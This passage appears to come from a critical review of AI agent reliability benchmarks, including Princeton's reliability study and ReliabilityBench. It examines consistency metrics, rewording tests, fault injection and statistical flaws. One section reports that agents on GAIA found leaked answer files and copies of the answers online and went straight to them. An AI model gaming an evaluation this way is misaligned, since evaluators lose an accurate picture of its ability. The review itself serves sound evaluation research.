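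The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also counts partial changes, such as a rise from one success to two. It takes the change in successes for each task, drops the zeros and ranks the rest by size. It then adds up the ranks of the improvements. If four tasks change by +1, −1, +2 and +3, their ranks are 1.5, 1.5, 3 and 4. The improvements add up to 8.5 out of 10, where an even balance would give 5. (Four tasks would be far too few for a firm conclusion.)

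The researchers compared the original tasks with several altered conditions:

- **Cosmetic changes.** Two of the three runs used a desktop with a different cursor size, dock position, icon style and time zone, and in one of them a different wallpaper.
- **Clarified instructions.** GPT-5 rewrote each instruction to include details that the scoring program checked but the original did not mention.
- **Retries.** The agent could try again up to five times after a failure. It learned either only that it had failed or also what was wrong.
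- **Plans from earlier runs.** Starting from the clarified instructions, the agent received a plan drawn from its own earlier successes and failures, which the researchers then refined once.

The table gives the share of tasks that succeeded in all three runs.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
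| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries, told only of failure | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries with feedback | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
| Clarified, with refined plan | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

Ambiguous instructions had a large effect on consistency. One instruction asked for a note on a presentation slide, which could mean a visible comment or the speaker's notes. The agent added a comment, but the scoring program was written to check for speaker's notes. If an agent chooses one meaning in one run and the other in the next, its results vary although both choices are reasonable. With clarified instructions, GPT-5 succeeded every time on 48 more tasks and Claude on 22 more. Both gains were statistically significant. Kimi's gain of nine tasks was not, although its number of successes per task did rise significantly.

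These gains don't all reflect greater consistency. GPT-5's single-run success rate rose by 10.5 percentage points, almost as much as its pass^3. Clarified instructions also contain information that the originals lacked, so they don't keep the same meaning. Some clarifications worked around errors in the benchmark. For example, one original task asked for five addresses, but the scoring program accepted only a document with three. The feedback after failed attempts also drew on the scoring rules, which an agent would not have in ordinary use.

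The cosmetic changes are closer to a test of variant consistency, because the correct result stays the same. The number of tasks Claude completed successfully every time fell by a net 20, which was significant. The net drops of ten for GPT-5 and one for Kimi were not significant. This is modest evidence that a task's surroundings affect consistency, though a different time zone might not be purely cosmetic for a task that involves dates.

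Removing randomness from the model did not eliminate inconsistency between runs. The researchers ran three smaller models at temperature zero, with calculations that did not depend on how the server grouped requests. The number of tasks completed in all three runs rose for OpenCUA and UI-TARS-1.5 but fell for a Qwen model. For all three models, pass^3 remained well below the success rate. Since each model would now respond identically to identical screens, the remaining differences presumably began on the desktop, for instance in its timing.

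Paired tests can show whether a change makes an agent more or less reliable overall, but they are less suited to measuring variant consistency. If a rewording helps 30 tasks and harms 30 others, McNemar's statistic is zero, even though the rewording affected 60 tasks. The total number of changed tasks, g + l, would be more informative, but chance alone also moves tasks in both directions, so a tester would need to know how many changes to expect between two identical conditions.

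### Longer tasks

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) examined how results change with task length. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and grouped them by how long each would take a person. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds. The table shows the averages for the simpler scaffold. Partial credit is the weighted share of subtasks the agent completed.

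| | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, all tasks | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| Partial credit, software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Partial credit, web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Partial credit, documents | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Agents succeeded less often on longer tasks, but the kind of work mattered more than the length. As tasks got longer, partial-credit scores halved for software tasks but barely changed for document tasks. The time a person takes is a poor guide to the number of actions an agent needs, since some document tasks that take a person 45–60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls.

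Models that did about equally well on short tasks could differ widely on long ones. Llama 3.3 70B completed 74.7% of the shortest tasks and 54.5% of the longest, while Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the shortest and 34.3% of the longest.

Khanal and colleagues define their reliability curve as pass^k at each task length, but their main results are success rates and partial credit. These results show that agents fail more often on long tasks, but they don't show whether repeated runs agree less.

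They also report that long tasks increase the variance of results by a factor of about 2.4 to 2.6 for the four strongest models, and they interpret the increase as a sign of ability. Most of it follows from the lower success rates on long tasks. MiniMax M2.5 succeeded in 93.9% of runs on the two shorter groups and 83.2% on the two longer ones. If p̄ is the success rate, p̄(1 − p̄) rises from 0.057 to 0.140, a factor of 2.4, close to the reported 2.6.

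Another claim is that success declines faster than it would if errors at each step were independent. Qwen3 30B, for example, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If a long task were equivalent to four independent short ones, its success rate would be 0.758⁴ = 33.0%, but it was 22.2%. However, eight of the ten models did better on tasks of 30–120 minutes than this calculation predicts. The claim holds for more models on tasks of 5–30 minutes, so the evidence is mixed. Limits on the length of each run may have cut off some attempts at long tasks.

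### What repetition cannot detect

If an agent completes a Thinkingbox task in all 20 runs, its true success rate with that opening request is probably at least 86%. An agent with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of 20 successes in a row. But because every run uses the same opening request, the runs can't show whether the agent's success depends on the wording, as it does for the invented agent C. Another hundred runs of that request would make the estimate of run noise more precise but would not detect that dependence.

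## Rewording the request: the Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues ran tasks several times in their original wording and several times in reworded form, to test the effects of both repetition and wording. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The first version, from February 2026, covered 14 models. The final version, for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, includes four newer models and a corrected formula.

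### The twelve metrics

The study divides reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics between them.

| Dimension | What the metrics compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Results, types of action, order of actions, and resource use across repeated runs |
| Robustness (3) | Success rates before and after tool faults, changes in data and tool formats, and rewording |
| Predictability (3) | The agent's stated confidence and its actual results |
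| Safety (2) | How many tasks involve a broken rule, and how serious the violations are |

Of the twelve metrics, outcome consistency and prompt robustness matter most here. Outcome consistency is the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks, where p̂ is the observed success rate on one task. Prompt robustness is the success rate with the new wordings divided by the rate with the original ones, capped at 1. An agent that succeeds in 60% of runs with the original wordings and 45% with the new ones scores 0.75.

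### The experiment

The tasks came from two benchmarks. GAIA contributed 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine several pieces of information. Its scoring program checks the agent's short final answer against the correct one and allows only small differences in format. The other 26 tasks were airline requests from τ-bench, which were scored by checking the final state of the database. Each benchmark had its own scaffold, which all the models used.

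According to the paper, every agent attempted every task five times in the original wording. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, don't offer that setting, so they ran with their defaults. Differences in consistency between reasoning models and other models may therefore come partly from the settings.

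GPT-4o then wrote five new versions of each request, which the researchers stored and reused. They defined four strengths of rewording, illustrated below with invented versions of the refund request.

| Strength | Main changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Synonyms, more or less formal language | "Kindly cancel booking 4471 and return the fare to the card used for payment." |
| Medium | New order and sentence structure | "The card I paid with should get the fare back once you've cancelled booking 4471." |
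| Strong | Casual rewriting, with some information left implicit | "So I'm not flying after all. It's booking 4471, and the money can go back where it came from." |
| Naturalistic | Typing errors, abbreviations, fragments | "pls cancel bookng 4471, refund to same card thx" |

The main results use the naturalistic versions. In τ-bench, the researchers also told the simulated customer to keep using the new style in its follow-up messages.

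Naturalistic rewording combines typing errors, missing words and new phrasing, so any of these could cause a lower success rate. In the Brittlebench tests, typing errors and similar changes affected Claude Opus 4.5 much more than paraphrases did. A low prompt robustness score therefore doesn't show that an agent has trouble with well-written paraphrases.

### Success rates rose faster than reliability

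Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, lists the same 15 agents as the final paper. The newest is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, so later models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra have no scores.

The next table compares three of the 15 models. The GAIA figures come from Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. The τ-bench figures come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* and *GPT-5.2* pages and its *Agent* page for GPT-5.5. The two approximate values are calculated from the dashboard's averages over both benchmarks. The GPT-5.2 results are for the model without extended reasoning.

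| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GAIA** | | | |
| Success rate | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| **τ-bench airline, 26 tasks** | | | |
| Success rate | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
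| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | about 0.82 |
| Prompt robustness | 1.00 | 0.87 | about 0.99 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of development brought large gains in success rates but only small gains in reliability. They found moderate improvement on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. According to the dashboard, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. For GPT-5.5, this depends on which version counts as the predecessor, because it scores higher than the version of GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning.

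The overall score depends only slightly on how an agent handles rewording. It averages consistency, robustness and predictability, leaving out safety so that a good average cannot hide rare but serious failures. Outcome consistency and prompt robustness each contribute one-ninth of the score. One-third comes from the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's stated confidence (from 0 to 1) and its result (0 or 1).

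Most of the difference in overall reliability between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5 comes from the Brier score. On τ-bench, the Brier score rose from 0.38 to 0.84, which accounts for about 0.15 of the 0.18 rise in overall reliability. On GAIA, it accounts for the whole rise, because lower consistency cancelled out higher robustness.

The Brier score also depends on accuracy. An agent that always states 100% confidence has a Brier score equal to its success rate. Since the study found severe overconfidence on τ-bench, part of the measured gain in reliability there probably comes from higher success rates.

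The comparison between reliability and accuracy is also uneven, because one part of the reliability score started near its maximum. Claude 3 Haiku already had a robustness of 0.98 on τ-bench, which later models could hardly improve on, but a success rate of only 20.5%. A composite score that includes such a part will rise more slowly than accuracy even if agents improve in every way they can, so the separate metrics are more informative than the headline comparison.

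### Outcome consistency varies widely

Rabanser and colleagues describe outcome consistency as low across all models. On GAIA, the corrected scores range from 0.58 to 0.84. The four most accurate agents, with success rates between 68.5% and 79.2%, all score 0.83 or 0.84, so a capable agent can be fairly consistent. GPT-5.5, which is less accurate, scores only 0.60.

Claude 3 Haiku also scores 0.84, but mainly because it almost always fails. With a success rate of 12.9%, its outcome consistency can't be lower than 0.55. The study reports that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggests that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a problem. Consistent failure is a simpler explanation for at least part of this pattern, and the paper gives that explanation for agents that became more consistent on GAIA's harder questions.

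Agents also took similar kinds of actions across repeated runs, but the order varied. This pattern, called "what but not when" in the study, suggests unstable planning.

### Rewording, tool faults and new formats

On GAIA, prompt robustness ranges from 0.66 to 1.00. Fault robustness is at least 0.95 for 14 of the 15 agents. The exception is GPT-5.2, which scores 0.62 on GAIA but 1.00 on τ-bench. Environment robustness is at least 0.91 for all 15 agents. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but remain sensitive to superficial changes in wording.

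However, the fault test was much milder than the rewording test. The software picked 20% of tool calls for a fault, such as a timeout or a server error. According to the published pseudocode, it then retried each of these calls up to three times before the agent saw any error, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three retries would fail 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the time, so the agent would see an error in only 0.2 × 0.105 = 2.1% of its tool calls. In a run with ten calls, it would have about a 19% chance of seeing any error, whereas every reworded run began with a changed request. The near-perfect fault scores may show only that the agent rarely saw an error.

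The environment test also overlapped with the rewording test. In τ-bench, it changed tool names and data formats, such as "flight_number" to "flightNumber" and "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". In GAIA, it also changed the question by removing capital letters, writing out a date or adding "please" and "thank you". High environment scores on GAIA therefore suggest that agents can handle some small changes to a request and that the problem lies with heavier rewording.

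Most of the leading models lost little accuracy from rewording on τ-bench, while several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers attribute the difference to the number of possible ways to complete a task. An airline agent has a small set of tools, so a slightly different reading of the request often leads to the same actions. On GAIA, a slightly different reading can lead to a different web search and then to different sources.

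The design of the benchmarks may also contribute. GAIA accepts only a specific short answer, so an agent could find the right information but fail because the new wording made the required format less clear. In τ-bench's original design, the simulated customer already words its messages differently in every run. If the Princeton set-up kept this feature, it compared one set of varied wordings with another, which would make the effect of rewording look smaller.

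### Outcome consistency with few runs

With five runs, a task can get only three scores for outcome consistency. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but on some tasks four or all five runs will have the same outcome by chance.

| Result of five runs | Score | Probability for a coin-flipping agent |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 or 0–5 | 1 | 2/32 |
| 4–1 or 1–4 | 0.36 | 10/32 |
| 3–2 or 2–3 | 0.04 | 20/32 |

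The average score is (2 × 1 + 10 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.04) / 32 = 0.2. In general, if C is the true outcome consistency and K the number of runs per task, the formula gives on average

C + (1 − C) / K

A tester can remove this bias by calculating (K × score − 1) / (K − 1). With five runs, GPT-5.5's score of 0.60 on GAIA becomes 0.50, which means two runs of the same task would agree about 75% of the time. A score of 0.84 becomes 0.80, or 90% agreement. The correction doesn't change the agents' ranking as long as they all had the same number of runs.

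Some of the published results seem to rest on fewer than five runs per task. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 runs, and no whole number of successes out of 130 gives GPT-5.2's success rate of 60.3%. Three runs per task make 78, and 47 successes out of 78 is 60.3%. The success rates of GPT-5.5 (62 of 78) and Claude 3 Haiku (16 of 78) also fit three runs but not five, as do the outcome consistency scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku. Having so few runs biases outcome consistency upward. With three runs per task, an agent that succeeded or failed by coin flip would average 0.33. Removing this bias lowers GPT-5.2's score on τ-bench from 0.795 to 0.69 and Claude 3 Haiku's from 0.761 to 0.64.

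### The corrected formula

The first version of the study divided the variance of a task's results by p̂(1 − p̂), the variance expected at that task's success rate. It estimated the first variance by dividing by K − 1 instead of K, the number of runs, as is usual for small samples. For pass/fail results, this estimate always equals K/(K − 1) times p̂(1 − p̂), so with five runs the ratio was 1.25 for every task with mixed results. Subtracting the ratio from 1 gave −0.25, which the software replaced with 0.

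Every task therefore scored either 1 or 0, and the published score was the share of tasks with unanimous results. A task with four successes in five runs scored 0, the same as one with three. Princeton University's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* page still showed the old formula's value for τ-bench, 0.423 (11 of 26 tasks), and its *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page showed 0.538 (14 of 26).

Four readers independently noticed the mistake, and the final version uses (2p̂ − 1)². The Princeton researchers blame the K − 1 estimate, but using K instead would have made the ratio exactly 1, and every mixed task would still have scored 0. Dividing by 0.25, the largest possible variance, solved the problem. With that divisor, the K − 1 estimate would have been better because it removes the small-sample bias. A single task could then score below 0, and the researchers would have to keep those negative scores until they had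 averaged over tasks.

The score also ignores differences between wrong answers. In 2024, New York City's chatbot for businesses gave ten journalists different answers to the same question, all of them wrong. Rabanser and colleagues list this as a fault that low outcome consistency would have revealed. But the formula compares only successes and failures, so ten different wrong answers count as ten matching failures and score 1. Detecting the fault would require comparing the answers themselves.

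### What prompt robustness can hide

As with the invented agent C, gains on some tasks can hide losses on others. Suppose an agent runs each of 26 tasks once in the original wording and once reworded, and completes 16 of the originals. If rewording makes g failed tasks succeed and l successful tasks fail, the ratio before the cap is

1 + (g − l) / 16

| Tasks lost | Tasks gained | Prompt robustness | Tasks with a different result |
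|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.81 | 13 |

Customers of the second agent would get a different result on 10 of the 26 tasks if they used the other wording, yet it scores the same as an agent whose results never change. Some results would also change by chance. The study's data could help separate chance from wording. If results disagree more often across five rewordings of a task than across five identical runs, the extra disagreement is probably due to wording.

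**The cap turns some random variation into an apparent loss.** Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success on every run, whatever the wording, and makes 78 runs with the original wordings and 78 with new ones. In about half of such experiments, the reworded runs will do slightly worse by chance and the score will fall below 1, while in the rest the cap will hold the score at exactly 1. The average score is therefore about 0.95, even though wording has no effect on the agent. At a success rate of 20%, the average is about 0.9, so the cap overstates sensitivity more for weak agents.

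The cap also hides improvement. Claude 3 Haiku's score of 1.00 on τ-bench means only that it succeeded at least as often with the new wordings as with the originals. It succeeded only 16 times on the originals, so one more or one fewer success on the reworded tasks would change the uncapped ratio by about 0.06.

**Small samples make the τ-bench scores uncertain.** GPT-5.2's prompt robustness of 0.872 is consistent with 41 successes in 78 reworded runs, compared with 47 with the original wording. Its environment robustness of 0.894, which measures the effect of new data formats, is consistent with 42 successes, only one more than with rewording. Its results varied between identical runs on 6 of the 26 tasks. With that much variation, the number of successes would change by six or more in either direction about 8% of the time by chance.

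GAIA provides much stronger evidence because it has more than six times as many tasks. GPT-5.2's prompt robustness of 0.73 on GAIA means that its success rate fell from 33.2% to about 24% on the reworded tasks. If each of the five rewordings had one run, the drop is about five times the standard error and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

**The ratio makes similar losses look different.** On GAIA, GPT-5.2 lost about 9 percentage points and scored 0.73, while the agent with the highest success rate, 79.2%, lost about 9.5 points and scored 0.88. The ratio is a reasonable measure of what share of its successes an agent keeps, but a customer who wants to know how many more requests will fail needs the difference in percentage points. By that measure, the two agents are about equally sensitive. A rise in prompt robustness between model generations can therefore come from a higher success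 rate alone.

### Rewordings that change the task

These scores measure sensitivity to wording only if GPT-4o's versions ask for the same thing as the originals. The researchers told GPT-4o to preserve all the original information. They then removed formatting errors and discarded versions shorter than ten characters, but the paper doesn't describe any check by a person or a second model that the meaning stayed the same.

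In the paper's GAIA example, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, according to the most recent census. An agent has to work out that the tower is in France and that the capital of France is Paris, then find how many people live there. One of the naturalistic versions begins "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right?" and then asks for the population of Paris, which gives the agent the first two steps.

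The correct answer stays the same, but the new version supplies the first two steps. Those steps are easy for a current model, but in a harder question a similar hint could decide whether the agent succeeds. Easier rewordings raise the success rate on reworded tasks, which can offset real losses from other rewordings and push the ratio towards 1.

Besides making the question easier in one way, the same version makes it less precise by referring to "recent" census data, while the original specified the most recent. An agent could reasonably use an older census, and GAIA would mark the answer wrong.

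The airline example has similar problems, although it comes from the strong setting rather than the default. The original customer wants to check three bags and would like to leave after 11 a.m. In one reworded version, the customer has "a few bags with me", three in total, and wants nothing before 11. This version drops the word "checked" and turns a preference about time into a condition. An agent could sensibly ask about the bags, or make the defensible mistake of booking no checked bags.

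The instructions for naturalistic rewording also encouraged hedges such as "I think" and self-corrections such as "I mean". A customer who writes "I think it's booking 4471" expresses a doubt that wasn't in the original request, so a careful agent might check the booking before canceling it.

The paper prints only a few rewordings, so readers cannot tell how often they change the task. Such changes could raise or lower the scores. Agents clearly do worse on GAIA with GPT-4o's naturalistic versions, but it is unclear how much of the loss comes from phrasing and how much from a changed task.

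### Faulty answer keys and leaked answers

Errors in the original tasks also affect the scores. Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found faults in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues removed those 24 from their main analysis. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench airline tasks describes the faults as wrong answer keys, contradictions in the policy and ambiguous descriptions.

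An earlier edition of Princeton University's *Agent* page for o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, shows how much the exclusion can matter.

| o1 on τ-bench airline | All 50 tasks | 26 verified tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 49.6% | 72.3% |
| Consistency | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Predictability | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Robustness | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Safety | 0.89 | 0.93 |

These figures imply that o1 passed only 25% of its runs on the 24 faulty tasks. Its predictability improved because some correct solutions had been marked as failures in the full set, which made justified confidence look excessive. Across all agents, predictability and safety almost always improved with the verified tasks, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

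The formulas may explain this. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task correctly every time will be marked as failing every time, so its outcome consistency will be 1. An ambiguous task lowers outcome consistency, because the agent may interpret it differently in each run. The two kinds of fault can therefore cancel out. Prompt robustness changes even less, because a task the agent always fails adds nothing to either success rate and leaves their ratio unchanged. In earlier editions of Princeton University's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, original)* pages, the eight top-ranked agents scored between 0.84 and 1.00 on prompt robustness in both sets.

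GAIA had a different fault, which was that agents could find the correct answers. When the researchers audited their scaffold for the final version, they found that a folder agents could open contained a file with the answer, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and several websites hosted copies of the answers. The researchers report that in many cases agents went straight to one of those copies. An agent that finds the answer this way can succeed with any wording, so the leak could have hidden some sensitivity to rewording. The audit also found that a missing software component had made agents fail every task with an Excel file.

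The researchers closed these routes and repaired the scaffold before they produced the final results. Environment scores, which measure how well agents handle changed data and tool formats, differ considerably between the two editions of Princeton University's *Robustness on GAIA* page. The lowest score was 0.67 among 12 agents in the earlier edition and is 0.91 among 15 in the current one. The set of models also changed, so the repairs may not explain the whole difference. Agents on GAIA cope almost perfectly with new formats only in the later edition, but in both editions many agents lost accuracy when the researchers reworded the question.

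## Judging reworded tasks by their end state: ReliabilityBench

The Princeton study tested repetition, rewording and tool faults separately. Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, combined all three in one grid of short office and customer-service tasks. The benchmark also extends metamorphic testing from programs that return answers to agents that act. Metamorphic testing checks whether a result responds as it should to a known change in the input.

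### The action metamorphic relation

Gupta judges every run by an end-state check and ignores the agent's steps and its report. An action metamorphic relation is a pair (φ, ψ):

- φ turns one task description into another, for example by changing the order of its parts.
- ψ states how the correct final state for the new description relates to the correct final state for the original.

For most of Gupta's relations, ψ is the identity, so the final state should stay the same. A relation could also require a different final state. For example, if φ replaced the passenger Bob with Alice, ψ would replace Bob's name with Alice's in the booking.

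A small program called a verifier, v, compares the final state with the starting state S₀ and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. If S_f is the final state after the original request and S′_f the final state after the reworded one, the relation is

v(S_f, S₀) = v(S′_f, S₀)

Two runs meet this condition if both pass the verifier, even if their final states differ in something the verifier ignores. They also meet it if both fail, but this doesn't affect the published results, which count successful runs rather than matching pairs.

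τ-bench had already used end-state checks. Gupta's contribution was to use the end state as the standard for comparing rewordings. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, has since taken up the idea.

### One booking in three wordings

One published task reads "Book the cheapest flight from LON to PAR on 2026-01-05 for Bob." The database lists two flights with available seats, BA-200, priced at 500, and AA-500, priced at 300. The agent can search for flights, hold one, confirm a booking and view the itinerary. The two variants and the routes below are invented.

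| Version | Request | A possible route |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Book the cheapest flight from LON to PAR on 2026-01-05 for Bob." | Search, hold AA-500, confirm |
| Reordered | "For Bob, on 2026-01-05, from LON to PAR: book the cheapest flight." | Search, view itinerary, hold AA-500, confirm |
| New date format | "Book the cheapest flight from LON to PAR on 5 January 2026 for Bob." | Search with the date as written, find nothing, search for 2026-01-05, hold AA-500, confirm |

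After each run, the verifier checks that the reservation for AA-500 has the status "confirmed" and the passenger "Bob". All three routes pass this check, but an agent that books BA-200 fails it.

Even simple changes can alter a task's meaning. If the date were written as 05/01/2026, an American reader would take it as 1 May. Replacing "book" with "reserve" could lead a reasonable agent to hold the flight without confirming it, which the verifier would count as a failure. Gupta used a language model to write the paraphrases and does not describe any check that the variants kept their meaning.

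The original task may also be incomplete, because the confirmation tool requires payment information that neither the request nor the published starting data contains. An agent can pass by inventing a card number but fails if it stops to ask for one. Gupta reports missing payment information as a typical failure in the travel tasks and attributes it to poor handling of context, but the task may be at fault.

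The travel verifier also checks too little. It looks only at AA-500, so an agent that books both flights for Bob would pass. Two later benchmarks avoid this problem. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) accepts any action that produces the correct database, but the whole database must match, so an extra booking fails. *MobilePA-Bench* (2026) compares the changes an agent made with the changes it should have made, and rejects unrelated ones. Gupta's verifiers receive both the starting and the final state, so they could also reject unrelated changes.

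### The reliability surface

Gupta summarises an agent's behaviour with a function of three variables:

R(k, ε, λ) = the average over tasks of pass^k, at rewording strength ε and fault level λ

R(1, 0, 0) is the ordinary success rate. R(2, 0.2, 0.2) is the probability that two runs of a task both succeed when the request is moderately reworded and some tool calls go wrong. In principle, the surface can show whether an agent that copes with new wording and with faults separately fails when they occur together.

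The strength ε is a sum of weights, one for each kind of change in the request. The paper doesn't list the weights, and it describes the levels in two different ways.

| Strength | In the definition | In the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, light | Synonyms | Synonyms, new date formats, reordering |
| 0.2, medium | Also reordering and distractors | Also distractors, mid-task corrections and paraphrases |
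| 0.3, heavy | Also paraphrases and corrections | Not tested |

A distractor is irrelevant information, such as a remark about Bob's last holiday. A correction might read "on 6 January, sorry, 5 January". Both leave the correct booking unchanged, but they add content the agent has to ignore or reconcile, so they aren't plain rewordings.

The scale also puts different kinds of change on a single measure of severity, though nothing establishes that a distractor and a paraphrase together are twice as severe as a synonym and a new date format. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for detecting when an update makes an agent worse, recommends changing one component at a time so that testers can trace the cause. The same principle would favour reporting a separate result for each kind of rewording.

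At fault level λ = 0.2, each tool call has a 17.5% chance of a problem, such as a timeout, a rate limit (a temporary refusal after too many requests), an incomplete response or out-of-date data. An agent that makes five calls has a 62% chance of at least one problem. This test is much harsher than the Princeton study's, in which an agent would see an error in only about 2% of its calls.

### Results

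The benchmark has 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o in two scaffolds. In ReAct, the agent alternates between reasoning, acting and reading the result. Reflexion adds a step in which the agent reviews its failures and revises its approach.

ReliabilityBench ran each combination of task, model, scaffold, rewording strength and fault level twice. With three strengths and two fault levels, that makes 480 runs, or "episodes", for each of the two models. Another 320 episodes tested individual types of fault, for a total of 1,280.

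The table gives success rates, with the number of successful episodes calculated from the percentages.

| | Original wording | Light | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 160 episodes per level | 96.9% (155) | 88.1% (141) | 88.1% (141) |
| GPT-4o, 160 episodes per level | 95.0% (152) | 87.5% (140) | 88.8% (142) |
| Gemini with ReAct, 80 episodes per level | 97.5% (78) | | 90.0% (72) |
| Gemini with Reflexion, 80 episodes per level | 96.3% (77) | | 86.3% (69) |

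Gemini's success rate fell by 8.8 percentage points, or 14 episodes out of 160. The whole drop appeared at the light level, and the medium level's additional changes didn't affect the total. Gupta interprets the drop as brittleness to paraphrasing, but the light level contains no paraphrases under either description. Synonyms, and perhaps new date formats and reordering, are more likely causes. Distractors and corrections can't explain the initial drop either, although other changes could have offset their effects at the medium level.

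This result is easier to interpret than the Princeton ratio because Gemini failed only five of its 160 episodes with the original wording. Rewording could therefore turn at most five failures into successes, so these gains could offset at most five new failures in the overall success rate.

### Fourteen episodes from twenty tasks

If the 160 episodes at each level were independent, a drop of 14 successes would be about three times its standard error, which is strong evidence of a real effect. But the episodes come from only 20 tasks, each attempted eight times (twice in each scaffold, with and without faults), so one unlucky rewording could cause many failures.

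*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that allow for such groups. When all results in a group move together, the group counts as a single observation. Two extreme cases show how much this matters here, assuming that no task improved:

- If 14 tasks each lost one episode, the drop is nearly seven times the standard error calculated from the 20 tasks.
- If two tasks each lost seven episodes, it is only about one and a half times the standard error, which could easily be chance.

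Gupta doesn't publish results for each task, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth. Twenty groups are also few for this kind of calculation. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 as the standard minimum. The similar drop for GPT-4o is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from the same 20 tasks, so it doesn't show that other tasks would behave the same way.

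Gupta's conclusion from comparing scaffolds, that simpler agents are more robust, has even less support. ReAct lost six successful episodes out of 80 and Reflexion lost eight, and a difference of two episodes can't establish that conclusion. Khanal and colleagues provide better evidence on a related question. They compared ReAct with a scaffold that added a memory of earlier steps, and the memory didn't raise partial credit on long tasks for any of their ten models, though a memory scaffold isn't the same as Reflexion.

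### Rewording and faults in the same average

The paper's abstract attributes the fall from 96.9% to 88.1% to "perturbations alone", but half the episodes behind each figure included injected faults. That proportion was the same at every perturbation level, so including faults doesn't by itself create a drop between levels. But if a reworded request leads the agent to make more tool calls, the agent will also encounter more faults, and some of the apparent effect of wording would come from those faults.

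Separate results for runs without faults would settle this, and the chart of the reliability surface seems to provide them:

| | Original wording | Light | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 96.88% | 88.12% | 88.12% |
| Faults (λ = 0.2) | 91% | 85% | 84% |

The first row has the same values as the main results, which combine runs with and without faults, so the values can't be right in both places. If Gemini succeeded in 96.88% of runs without faults and 91% of runs with them, its combined rate would be about 94%. A rate of 96.88% is also impossible for 80 fault-free episodes, because it would require about 77.5 successes. The chart therefore can't separate the two effects.

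Taken at face value, the chart also shows no sign that rewording and faults worsen each other's effects. Medium rewording lowers performance by 8.8 points without faults, and faults lower it by about 6 points with the original wording. Together they lower it by about 13 points, slightly less than the sum. These figures contradict another of Gupta's stated findings, that performance falls more steeply with faults than with rewording.

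The tests of individual faults have a similar weakness to the comparison of scaffolds. Gupta calls rate limits the most damaging fault because agents succeeded in 75 of 80 episodes with rate limits, compared with 77 with a mixture of faults and 79 with timeouts.

### Does single-run success overstate reliability by 20–40%?

Gupta reports that pass@1 overestimates reliability by 20–40%. Testing this claim requires both pass@1 and pass^2. The main results table has a column labelled pass^2, but its values, 91.04% for Gemini and 90.42% for GPT-4o, are each model's success rate over all 480 episodes (437 and 434 successes). Gemini's 240 pairs of runs could not produce a pass^2 of 91.04%, because that would require 218.5 successful pairs.

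The only direct comparison covers ReAct runs without faults, grouped by task type. The last column shows how far pass@1 exceeds pass^2, as a percentage of pass^2.

| Tasks | pass@1 | pass^2 | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Customer support | 91.7% | 83.3% | 10% |
| Travel | 87.5% | 75.0% | 17% |
| Online shopping | 87.5% | 75.0% | 17% |

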